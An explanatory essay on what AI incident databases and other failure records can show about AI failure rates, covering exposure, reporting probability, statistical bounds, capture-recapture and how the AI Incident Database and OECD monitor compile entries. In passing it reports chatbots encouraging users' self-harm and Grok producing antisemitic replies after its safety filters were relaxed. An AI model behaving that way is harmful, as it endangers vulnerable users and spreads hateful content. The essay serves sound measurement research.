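# What published records of AI failures can show about how often AI systems fail

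## What counts as a failure record, and what a failure rate needs

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. It opened in 2020, and its editors work mainly from press coverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the AI field, reports that the database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024.

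A failure record is any published account or count of an AI system behaving wrongly or causing harm. The catalogue is one kind. Others include users' bug reports, the crash reports that some companies must file by law, and the documents in which developers describe faults in their own products. People consult all of these to judge how reliable AI systems are, but few of them show this directly. The database's yearly total illustrates the difficulty.

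A rise in recorded failures like the one in 2025 has four possible explanations. AI systems may have failed in a larger share of uses. People may have used them more, while the failure rate per use stayed the same. The public and the press may have reported a larger share of the failures they noticed, or become better at noticing them. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that one cannot tell these cases apart from the count alone, although each would call for a different policy.

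The rise in recorded incidents probably has more than one cause. Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, attributed the previous year's rise to wider use of AI and greater public awareness, and thought that more frequent reporting might also have contributed. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, thinks closer media scrutiny partly explains the increase. Neither source estimates the size of these effects. Unlike the database, a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey found no rise in the share of organisations reporting AI incidents, which was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. But among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, so the survey is not evidence that nothing changed.

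### Why the yearly count keeps moving

The total for a given year also changes after publication. According to the trade magazine Voice&Data, researchers at the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI's figure. Late entries can account for the gap. The editors number entries in the order they add them but date each one by its event. In the *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026), the first event dated 2026 is number 1328. Between that entry and number 1361, the last of the batch, 17 entries describe events from 2025. That is close to the gap of 16, though the match depends on the exact day each group took its count.

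The 2025 total has kept growing since. Atherton's later *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), for May to July, lists 148 new entries, at least 37 of them dated 2025. Those alone would bring the 2025 total to about 400.

Late entries also affect published growth rates. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023. A year later, Reuel described the 233 incidents of 2024 as a 56.4% increase, which implies that the 2023 count had since grown by about a fifth, to about 149. Comparing the counts as first published, 123 and 233, would have given an 89% increase. The 2026 edition still gives 233 for 2024, even though the winter batch of new entries includes seven events from that year. Its 55% increase therefore seems to compare two early counts, which is arguably fairer but differs from the method behind the previous year's 56.4%.

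### The terms, with one example

A *failure* is an occasion on which an AI system behaves wrongly or causes harm. For example, a chatbot on a railway company's website fails if it tells a passenger that a ticket is refundable when it is not. If she buys the ticket because of that advice and loses her money, the failure has led to an *incident*, an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. If a clerk corrects the advice before she pays, the event is a *near miss*.

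Definitions differ on whether the near miss counts as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the database's current definition, which includes "near harm" events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves "incident" for actual harm and classifies potentially harmful events as hazards, as its *Name it to tame it* explains. The clerk's correction would thus be an incident in the first system and a hazard in the second. Aviation uses the words differently again. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them.

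Failure records can include harms from AI systems that worked as their users intended. Of the 346 incidents in the Cybernews tally, 179 involved deepfakes, which are synthetic voices, images or video that impersonate someone. In many of these cases, the tool did what its user wanted. MIT's incident tracker, which uses a language model to sort the database's entries, shows that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. A growing total is therefore weak evidence that AI systems malfunction more, even setting aside unreported cases.

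*Exposure* is the number of opportunities to fail. For the chatbot, it is the number of refund questions passengers ask, and for a driverless car it might be miles driven. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by exposure, for a stated kind of failure and use. The *reporting probability* is the chance that a failure ends up in a given record. This chance is low for the chatbot because many passengers never learn that the advice was wrong, and most who do will not tell a newspaper.

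Suppose passengers ask 100,000 refund questions in a year and the chatbot answers 200 of them wrongly. Passengers notice one wrong answer in ten, and one in five of those reaches the press, so the public record holds four failures. Each of the four explanations could double that count: twice as many questions, twice the error rate, twice the share of errors noticed, or twice the share of noticed errors reported.

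| What changes | Questions asked | Wrong answers | Wrong answers noticed | Failures published | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 100,000 | 200 | 20 | 4 | 0.2% |
| More failures per use | 100,000 | 400 | 40 | 8 | 0.4% |
| More use | 200,000 | 400 | 40 | 8 | 0.2% |
| Better detection | 100,000 | 200 | 40 | 8 | 0.2% |
| More reporting | 100,000 | 200 | 20 | 8 | 0.2% |

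The chatbot became less reliable in only one of the four cases, but the press reported the same eight failures in all four.

Comparisons between real products have the same problem. In the Cybernews tally, ChatGPT appears in 35 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. The tally doesn't record how much people used each product, and most entries name no product at all, so these counts don't show that ChatGPT is three times as dangerous as the others. The number of reports can also jump for reasons unrelated to AI. At least a dozen entries in the batch for May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton decided to search local coverage there and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

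Santoro considers driverless cars the one field of AI in which regulators can observe both failures and exposure. Hiring software is more typical. He cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

### Why a rate belongs to a use

The model behind the railway's chatbot may also power a homework helper and a tool for drafting contracts. Each is a separate *deployment*, meaning a model as one product offers it, with its own instructions, tools, safeguards and users. We have no reason to expect all three to fail at the same rate.

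A model's error rate can vary greatly with the kind of question it is asked. KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions described by Stanford HAI, tests whether language models can distinguish what someone knows from what they merely believe. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 98.2% on tasks involving true beliefs but 64.4% on tasks where the user states a false belief as their own. Its error rate was therefore about twenty times higher on the second kind of task, at 35.6% compared with 1.8%. Which rate better describes the model in service depends on what its users type, and real conversations may differ from both kinds of benchmark question.

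The definition of the failure matters as much as the use. Two of the benchmarks in the same survey report a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model produces false information. When summarising news articles on one benchmark, the 15 leading models have rates from 1.8% to 5.4%. When answering factual questions across six domains on the other, 26 models have rates from 22% to 94%. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the task it was measured on. The two benchmarks also use different lists of models and different scoring, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading.

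A product's failure rate can also change while its name stays the same. In July 2025, xAI updated its chatbot Grok in a way that relaxed the safety filters, and shortly afterwards users were sharing antisemitic and violent replies. A failure rate measured in June would have been a poor guide to Grok's behavior just after the update.

### Who writes the records, and for what purpose

Editors of press-based databases write entries to help others avoid repeating a failure. McGregor intended the AI Incident Database for product managers and engineers who want to know what can go wrong before they release something similar. He also hoped researchers would use it to follow trends, which is a more demanding use. The OECD runs a second press-based database, an automated monitor that collects news in several languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had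 for all of 2025, so the way a database collects incidents can affect its total more than a year of change in AI does.

Users write bug reports and complaints, usually to get a fault fixed or to warn other users. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls those that companies collect "incident analogues", because they serve some of the purposes of incident reports without using the word "harm".

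Under *mandatory reporting*, the law requires companies to notify an authority of defined events within a set time, so that regulators can spot dangerous products. In the United States, such rules cover crashes of automated vehicles. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 also require reports from AI developers, but only for the most serious events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries, finds that AI incident reporting is not yet widespread.

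Developers write *model cards* and *system cards* for customers, regulators and outside researchers. These documents describe a model or system, how it was tested and its known limits.

Finally, developers and some researchers sample *production traffic*, the real conversations or tasks that a released system handles, to measure how many went wrong. Because they know the size of the sample, they get both failures and exposure from the same source.

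### Where judgement comes back in

Failure records are appealing largely because they seem not to depend on an evaluator's opinion. A test's designer chooses the questions and decides which answers are wrong, whereas a crash happens whether or not anyone is running a test. Developers also publish few comparable safety results. When Stanford HAI looked for seven leading models' results on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible use, most were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks.

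McGregor designed the database to keep "objective facts", which were the title, source and dates of a report, apart from the "subjective" labels that analysts add later. In practice, the distinction is less clear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which McGregor co-wrote, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm to families has no obvious end, so editors must decide even the date of the incident. They must also decide whether such a scandal is one incident or thousands. A single entry in the database covers at least 19 occasions on which Waymo's driverless cars reportedly passed stopped school buses.

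Someone has to decide what counts as a failure. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) describe a backlog of submissions that did not qualify because no harm had yet occurred, including a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China. Harm can be hard to establish even for accepted entries. In one set of classifications in the AI Incident Database, 41 incidents had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

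The database requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in a harm, and its editors record allegations without ruling on each one, so an entry does not establish that the AI caused the harm. The entry on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, for example, includes reports that differ on how much technology or people were to blame. Aviation has investigators to determine causes, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI databases have no equivalent.

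Publishing a failure is also a decision, and several people can keep it out of the record. A journalist has to find the story worth covering, and someone then has to submit it. Companies often know the most about a failure, but McGregor observes that a written account of harm can be used against them in court. In the railway example, the company has a log of every conversation, while the public record covers only the few passengers whose complaints drew enough attention.

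## What statistics can recover from an incomplete count

In the railway example, passengers asked 100,000 refund questions, the chatbot answered 0.2% of them wrongly, and one wrong answer in fifty reached the press. Multiplying these three numbers gives the four published failures. The same multiplication applies to any failure record:

*expected reports = failure rate × exposure × reporting probability*

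The result is an average, so the actual count will vary around it by chance. The formula also assumes that every report describes a real failure and that nobody counts the same failure twice.

The count estimates only the product of exposure, failure rate and the share of failures reported, so knowing the exposure exactly still leaves the other two unknown. If two systems have the same exposure, and one fails twice as often but its users report half as large a share of its failures, both will have the same expected count, however long the counting goes on.

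### How much the reporting probability matters

Suppose a record holds 12 reports about a product that handled 10 million sessions. If users report one failure in ten, there were about 120 failures, or 12 per million sessions. If they report one in a thousand, there were about 12,000, or 1,200 per million.

Sampling error is much smaller than this hundredfold difference. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A count of 12 then gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.2 to 21 for the average count, so the top of the range is about 3.4 times the bottom.

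| Share of failures reported | Failures implied by 12 reports | Failures per million sessions | 95% range from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 1.2 | 0.62 to 2.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 120 | 12 | 6.2 to 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,200 | 120 | 62 to 210 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 620 to 2,100 |

More data would reduce the sampling error. With ten times as many sessions and 120 reports, the top of the range would be only about 1.4 times the bottom. But the gap between the rows of the table would stay the same, because it comes from not knowing the reporting probability. An error bar calculated from the count alone leaves out this larger uncertainty.

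### What verified failures can prove

Some conclusions hold whatever the reporting probability is. If investigators have verified 12 separate failures of a product over some period, at least 12 happened. If the product handled no more than 10 million sessions in that period, its failure rate was at least 1.2 per million sessions. Unreported failures could only make the true rate higher.

Calculating this lower bound requires an upper limit on exposure, which is often easier to find than the exact amount. For example, a company may not publish how many sessions its product handled, but a trial limited to 500 customers can't have produced 10 million sessions in a week.

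An incomplete count gives a lower bound on failures, so it can show that a system fails more often than its developer claims, but it can't show on its own that the system fails less often. Suppose a developer claims at most one failure per 10 million sessions, and 12 failures have been verified over 10 million sessions or fewer. If the claim were true, the chance of 12 or more failures would be less than one in a billion, so the claim is almost certainly false, however many failures went unreported. If the developer had instead claimed 20 failures per 10 million sessions, the 12 verified cases would neither contradict nor support the claim, since there may have been thousands more.

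The refutation works only if the 12 failures are real, distinct and of the kind the claim covers. A single verified failure proves much less. As *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains, it refutes a claim that a program never fails, but leaves open whether the program's failure rate is acceptable.

Lower bounds can also be far too low to be useful. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for 2024 cases in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and found two. From OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, they put the number of such conversations in the United States that year at about 2.4 million. That estimate rests on several rough assumptions, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the true number would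 still be thousands of times larger than the lower bound.

Their figure for 2025 has a different problem, which is that it counts cases not verified as failures. Twelve database entries gave a lower bound of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all from two *composite narratives*, which are single entries that describe many events or a general pattern as one incident. One of the two was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. A user can show such signs and still get a good answer, so the total isn't a strict lower bound on failures.

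### When nobody has reported a failure

A record with no failures in it can still limit how high the failure rate is, provided that someone would have noticed and recorded them. Let *r* be the failure rate and *n* the number of independent uses. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − *r*, so the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The *zero-failure bound* at 95% confidence is the value of *r* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

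(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* uses would be less than 5%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests of AI models and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. One of the tests is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that a model should refuse. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.57%. This bound holds only for requests like those in the test, and only if the 520 requests differ enough to count as separate trials.

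Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. A clean test of a given size provides less evidence when the failure is rarer. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate of either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same run favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, because a model with either rate would probably get through 520 prompts without a failure.

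In a test, someone checks every answer. In public use, only a share *p* of failures gets reported, so the chance that a given use leads to a reported failure is *p* × *r*. Putting this in place of *r* in the calculation above gives a weaker bound:

*r* ≈ 3/(*pn*)

If nobody has reported a failure in 10 million sessions, and people report every failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per million sessions. If people report one failure in ten, the bound is 3 per million, and if they report one in a thousand, it is 300 per million. If users have no way to recognise the failure, as when a passenger never learns that her refund advice was wrong, the reporting rate could be zero and there is no bound.

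### Comparing two counts

People often use failure records to compare two products, or the same product in two years. The ratio of the true rates follows from applying the observation formula to each:

*rate A / rate B = (reports per use of A / reports per use of B) × (reporting probability of B / reporting probability of A)*

If the two reporting probabilities are equal, the last term is 1 and drops out. The comparison is then sound even if nobody knows the shared probability. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more reliable than totals, since a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels.

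But a modest change in the share of failures that people report can reverse the result. Suppose a product attracts 120 reports from 10 million sessions in one year and 360 reports from 20 million sessions in the next. Reports per session have risen by half. But if the share of failures reported also doubled, from 1% to 2%, the true failure rate fell by a quarter.

Driving statistics contain an example of unequal reporting. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the rate of reported crashes for human drivers in the United States as 190 per 100 million miles. It also cites research suggesting that drivers leave many crashes unreported, which would put the true rate at about 382. A hypothetical driverless fleet that recorded all of its crashes and had 300 per 100 million miles would have a rate 58% higher than the reported human rate but 21% lower than the estimated one.

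The reporting probability can also change when nobody's reporting habits do. Suppose people report half of all severe failures but only 1% of mild ones. If there are 10 severe failures and 1,000 mild ones in the first year, people report about 15. If there are 20 severe failures and 500 mild ones in the second year, they again report about 15. The number of reports stays the same even though total failures have almost halved and severe failures have doubled. Counting reports of severe and mild failures separately would avoid this problem.

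An analyst can rarely show that two reporting probabilities are equal but may be able to argue that they are close. If they differ by no more than a factor of two, the true ratio of failure rates lies between half and twice the observed ratio, before allowing for sampling error. A tripling of reports per use would then still indicate a real rise in failures, but a 50% increase could come from changes in reporting alone. Without any limit on how much the reporting probabilities differ, the reports can't show whether the failure rate changed. *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024), an econometrics paper, concludes that for a class of comparisons over time, the bounds on the answer become uninformative if underreporting can take any value.

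### Bounds without guessing the missing data

The limits in the last few paragraphs are examples of *partial identification*, which uses data and stated assumptions to narrow an unknown quantity to a range. The economist Charles Manski began developing the approach in 1989 for surveys with missing answers. It starts by assuming nothing about the missing data.

Suppose a company picks 1,000 sessions at random and checks whether its system failed in each. It finds 18 failures in the 900 sessions it can settle, but the logs for the other 100 are incomplete. If none of those 100 failed, the failure rate in the sample is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. If all of them did, it is 118 in 1,000, or 11.8%. The true rate must lie between the two. This range is 10 percentage points wide, the same as the share of sessions with missing data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives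 this equality as the general rule.

Analysts usually avoid such a wide range by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, which here gives a failure rate of 18 in 900, or 2%. That estimate may be wrong if the system tends to crash and lose its log in sessions where it fails. A weaker assumption is often easier to defend. If engineers can show that sessions with incomplete logs fail at most three times as often as the others, there were at most six more failures, and the range narrows to between 1.8% and 2.4%.

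Without assumptions about the missing cases, a public failure record barely narrows the possible failure rate, because the outcome of almost every use is unknown. With 12 verified failures in 10 million sessions and no information about the rest, the rate could be anything from 1.2 per million to nearly 100%. A useful upper limit requires outside evidence about reporting. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) suggests earlier studies of misreporting and administrative data as sources for such limits. If an audit showed that people report between 1% and 10% of a product's failures, the 12 reports would imply between 12 and 120 failures per million sessions. Allowing for sampling error in the count widens this range to between about 6 and 210.

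Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying Manski's bounds to the AI Incident Database to study whether more automated systems cause harm more often. They note that the range of possible answers widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. They have not yet applied the method to data, which they say would require, among other things, the number of deployments behind the incidents.

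### Estimating missed cases from overlapping lists

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. The marked share of the second group is an estimate of the share of the whole population they caught the first time.

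Suppose one list of AI incidents contains 60 events, another contains 40, and 12 events are on both. The first list includes 12 of the 40 events on the second, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The two lists together contain 88 different events, so about 112 are missing from both.

| | On the second list | Not on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| **On the first list** | 12 | 48 |
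| **Not on the first list** | 28 | Unknown (estimate: 112) |

The estimate depends on conditions that AI incident lists are unlikely to meet. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) lists the usual ones: the population must not change during the count, neither list may contain duplicates or cases that don't belong, and the analyst must be able to match every event that is on both lists. If two databases describe some of the same events so differently that the analyst misses 3 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 267.

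The most important condition is that being on one list doesn't affect an event's chance of being on the other. Lists that draw on the same news violate this condition. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and newspapers cover 80 of them. The editors of two databases choose stories from those newspapers, each without seeing the other's choices. One picks 60 of the 80 and the other picks 40, so on average 30 events will be on both lists. The method then gives 60 × 40 / 30 = 80. This is the number of incidents the newspapers covered, and it leaves out the other 920, which had no chance of being on either list.

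The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both draw on news reports, so they overlap more than independent lists would, which lowers the estimate of the total number of incidents. If one group of editors also copies entries from the other, the overlap grows and the estimate falls further. Lists can also be dependent without any copying. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) describes cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital records, where severe cases are more likely to appear in both. Similarly, a fatal AI failure is more likely than a mild one to attract the attention of both a journalist and a regulator.

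This kind of dependence makes the estimate too low, and *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports that such dependence is common in public health and demography. But if one database covers mainly English-language news and the other mainly Chinese-language news, few events will be in both, and the estimate will be too high.

Sun and colleagues replace the assumption of independence with a limit on how dependent the lists are. They measure dependence with an odds ratio, which is the odds that an event on the first list is also on the second, divided by the odds that an event not on the first list is on the second. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. In the example, that gives 112 missing events, and an odds ratio of 5 gives five times as many, or 560. An analyst who thinks the true ratio is between 1 and 5 can report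 a total of 200 to 648 incidents. This is a partial-identification range like the earlier ones, and the analyst can't tell from the two lists alone whether 5 is a high enough limit.

The method is more likely to work when failures reach the sources in different ways, as with a company's own log and a survey of its customers. Even then, it estimates only the number of failures, and calculating a rate still requires the exposure.

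A related method, the Good–Turing estimator (1953), uses the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next session will bring a new kind. If testers examine 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and find eight kinds of failure that each occurred only once, that chance is about 8 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if a developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough. On records of real work by coding agents, the bound was tighter than simpler ones that use the Good–Turing estimate. Both methods need sessions sampled from the use being studied, or a known correction for sampling from elsewhere, and press reports provide neither.

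### Why very low rates need enormous exposure

The zero-failure bound implies that demonstrating a failure rate below *r* at 95% confidence requires about 3/*r* uses without a failure. That is about 3,000 uses for a rate of one in a thousand and 3 billion for one in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what this means for software on which lives depend. They cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. One copy of a system would take about 340,000 years to accumulate three billion failure-free hours. The requirement isn't excessive, because by their calculation a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

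They also calculate that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. Someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failing would first have to observe it doing so for a billion hours.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, almost twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They also mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

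Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock made the calculation.

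Measuring a rate takes far more exposure than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

Popular chatbots accumulate exposure much faster than cars. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. If each user had only one conversation a week, the total would reach 3 billion in under a month. For such a product, the limiting term in 3/(*pn*) is usually *p*, because almost nobody checks whether those conversations went wrong.

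### What conservative Bayesian inference adds

The calculations so far use only the record of failures. Engineers usually know more, such as how a system's designers built and checked it, and Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts from a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When there are few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior. An engineer who chooses a prior for mathematical convenience may add unjustified assumptions.

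In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the engineer states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applied this to the claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. In its example, the designers aim for a death rate 100 times lower than the human one and, before road testing, are 90% confident they have achieved it. In the least favourable case that fits this belief, the cars either only just meet the target or are very slightly worse than human drivers.

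The odds in favour of the cars therefore start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the designers start with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million is between these two figures.

The method can require more evidence than the classical calculation, or less. In the first case, the reduction of 206 million miles comes entirely from the initial 90%, so someone has to justify that number. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual arguments could support very strong beliefs of this kind. If a development method has produced ten systems, all successful, and we know nothing else, their formula gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success. They thought even this was probably optimistic,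 since a new system may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter.

Being cautious about the prior can greatly increase the number of failure-free tasks needed to support a reliability claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered a claim that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 tasks without a failure are enough. With the conservative method and only partial beliefs taken from that prior, the program needs between about 39,000 and 47,000. With some sets of partial beliefs, a single failure rules out the claim, however long the program then runs without another.

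### Repeated faults and changing models

In their simplest form, all these methods treat each use as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. This assumption fits software poorly because one fault can cause many failures. Suppose an update breaks a chatbot's handling of dates and 12 users report it in one afternoon. The 12 failures still show how often the product failed in that period, but they are effectively one event, so the usual range of 6.2 to 21 is a poor guide to how many failures to expect next year. If the 12 reports instead came from three faults with four reports each, a rough calculation based on three independent events would give a range of about 2.5 to 35.

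A test with no failures is also weaker evidence if its prompts repeat one another. A test of 10,000 prompts might consist of 100 questions, each in 100 slightly different wordings. If a model handles all the wordings of a question in the same way, the test contains only 100 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, instead of the 0.03% that 10,000 independent trials would give.

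*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines this problem for a nuclear power plant's protection system. It finds that assuming independent trials can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software that fails unacceptably often may still be very likely to pass a long test without failing. Its conservative method lets engineers include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

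Model updates break the assumption of a constant failure rate. If a product handles 10 million sessions a month for a year with no reported failures, and every failure gets reported, the upper bound for the year is 0.025 failures per million sessions. But if the developer replaced the model every month, the current model has handled only one month of that use, and its own upper bound is 0.3 per million. The lower bound applies to the current model only if there is reason to think it is at least as reliable as the earlier ones.

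An update that fixes a known fault doesn't automatically provide those grounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. A developer who restarts the count after each repair therefore discards unfavourable evidence because of an untested fix. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule from earlier work, in which the developer keeps the failure in the count and assumes the repair changed nothing. In their example with the uniform prior, one failure under this rule raises the requirement from 4,602 tasks to 9,229.

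Zhao and colleagues see one case in which data from before an update may still count. If a car has a separate safety system that can stop it, and that system determines most of the car's overall safety, the rate of serious failures might stay roughly constant when the driving software changes. They accept this only as a first approximation, because new driving software also changes the situations in which the safety system has to intervene. The same reservation would apply to a chatbot whose developer puts a new model behind an old safety filter.

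## Incident databases built from press reports

Three public databases collect AI incidents mainly from the press: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. They differ in how they find, accept and group stories, which affects what their totals mean.

### How a story becomes an entry

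The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in stories. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles about incidents they happen to read about, though some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

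Editors then decide whether the story describes an incident. Under the rules that Atherton and McGregor published in October 2026, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause or the main one, and deliberate misuse counts. A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot moving dangerously is an incident if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify either, so a chatbot could give thousands of wrong answers without adding an entry to the database.

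*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how editors of the AI Incident Database separately store submissions about harm that has yet to occur, which it calls "issues". For example, the finding that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software is an issue until the weakness leads to an accident. The editors keep adding to the rules they use to accept or reject reports, so what counts as an incident can also change over time.

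When a second newspaper covers an event, or a victim sues months later, editors add the new document to the existing entry. In late September 2026, the AI Incident Database's homepage, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed the newest entry as number 1697. The database contains fewer incidents than that because editors retire a number when they merge two entries. Mengesha and colleagues gave the total as 1,460 a few months earlier.

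The OECD's monitor is automated. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the groups each day concern AI. Language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary of each event and then from the individual articles. If the articles get different labels, the event gets the most common one. Another model then uses three of the articles to write the title and summary and fill in details such as the country and the severity.

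The OECD says in one place that its monitor records an average of around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it records 30. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, or about 14 a day, not counting hazards.

To avoid duplicates, the software compares each new event with the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and a language model decides whether any of them match. But the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death, the lawsuit that follows and the settlement could become three incidents, where the AI Incident Database would have one. In November 2024, the OECD also replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models. Until it finishes relabelling the earlier entries, a trend that spans that date may partly reflect the change in method.

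The AIAAIC repository grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2023) compared the details these databases record. AIAAIC listed each event's year, country, sector and operator. Because it gave only the year, its entries can't be compared month by month with other records. The AI Incident Database had fields for start and end dates, the system's developer and its level of autonomy.

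The AI Incident Database leaves most classification to outside groups. When the database held just over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues found that 214 had labels describing the harm and 188 had labels describing the technical cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository's automated tracker covers more of the database and sorts entries by cause, type of risk and severity.

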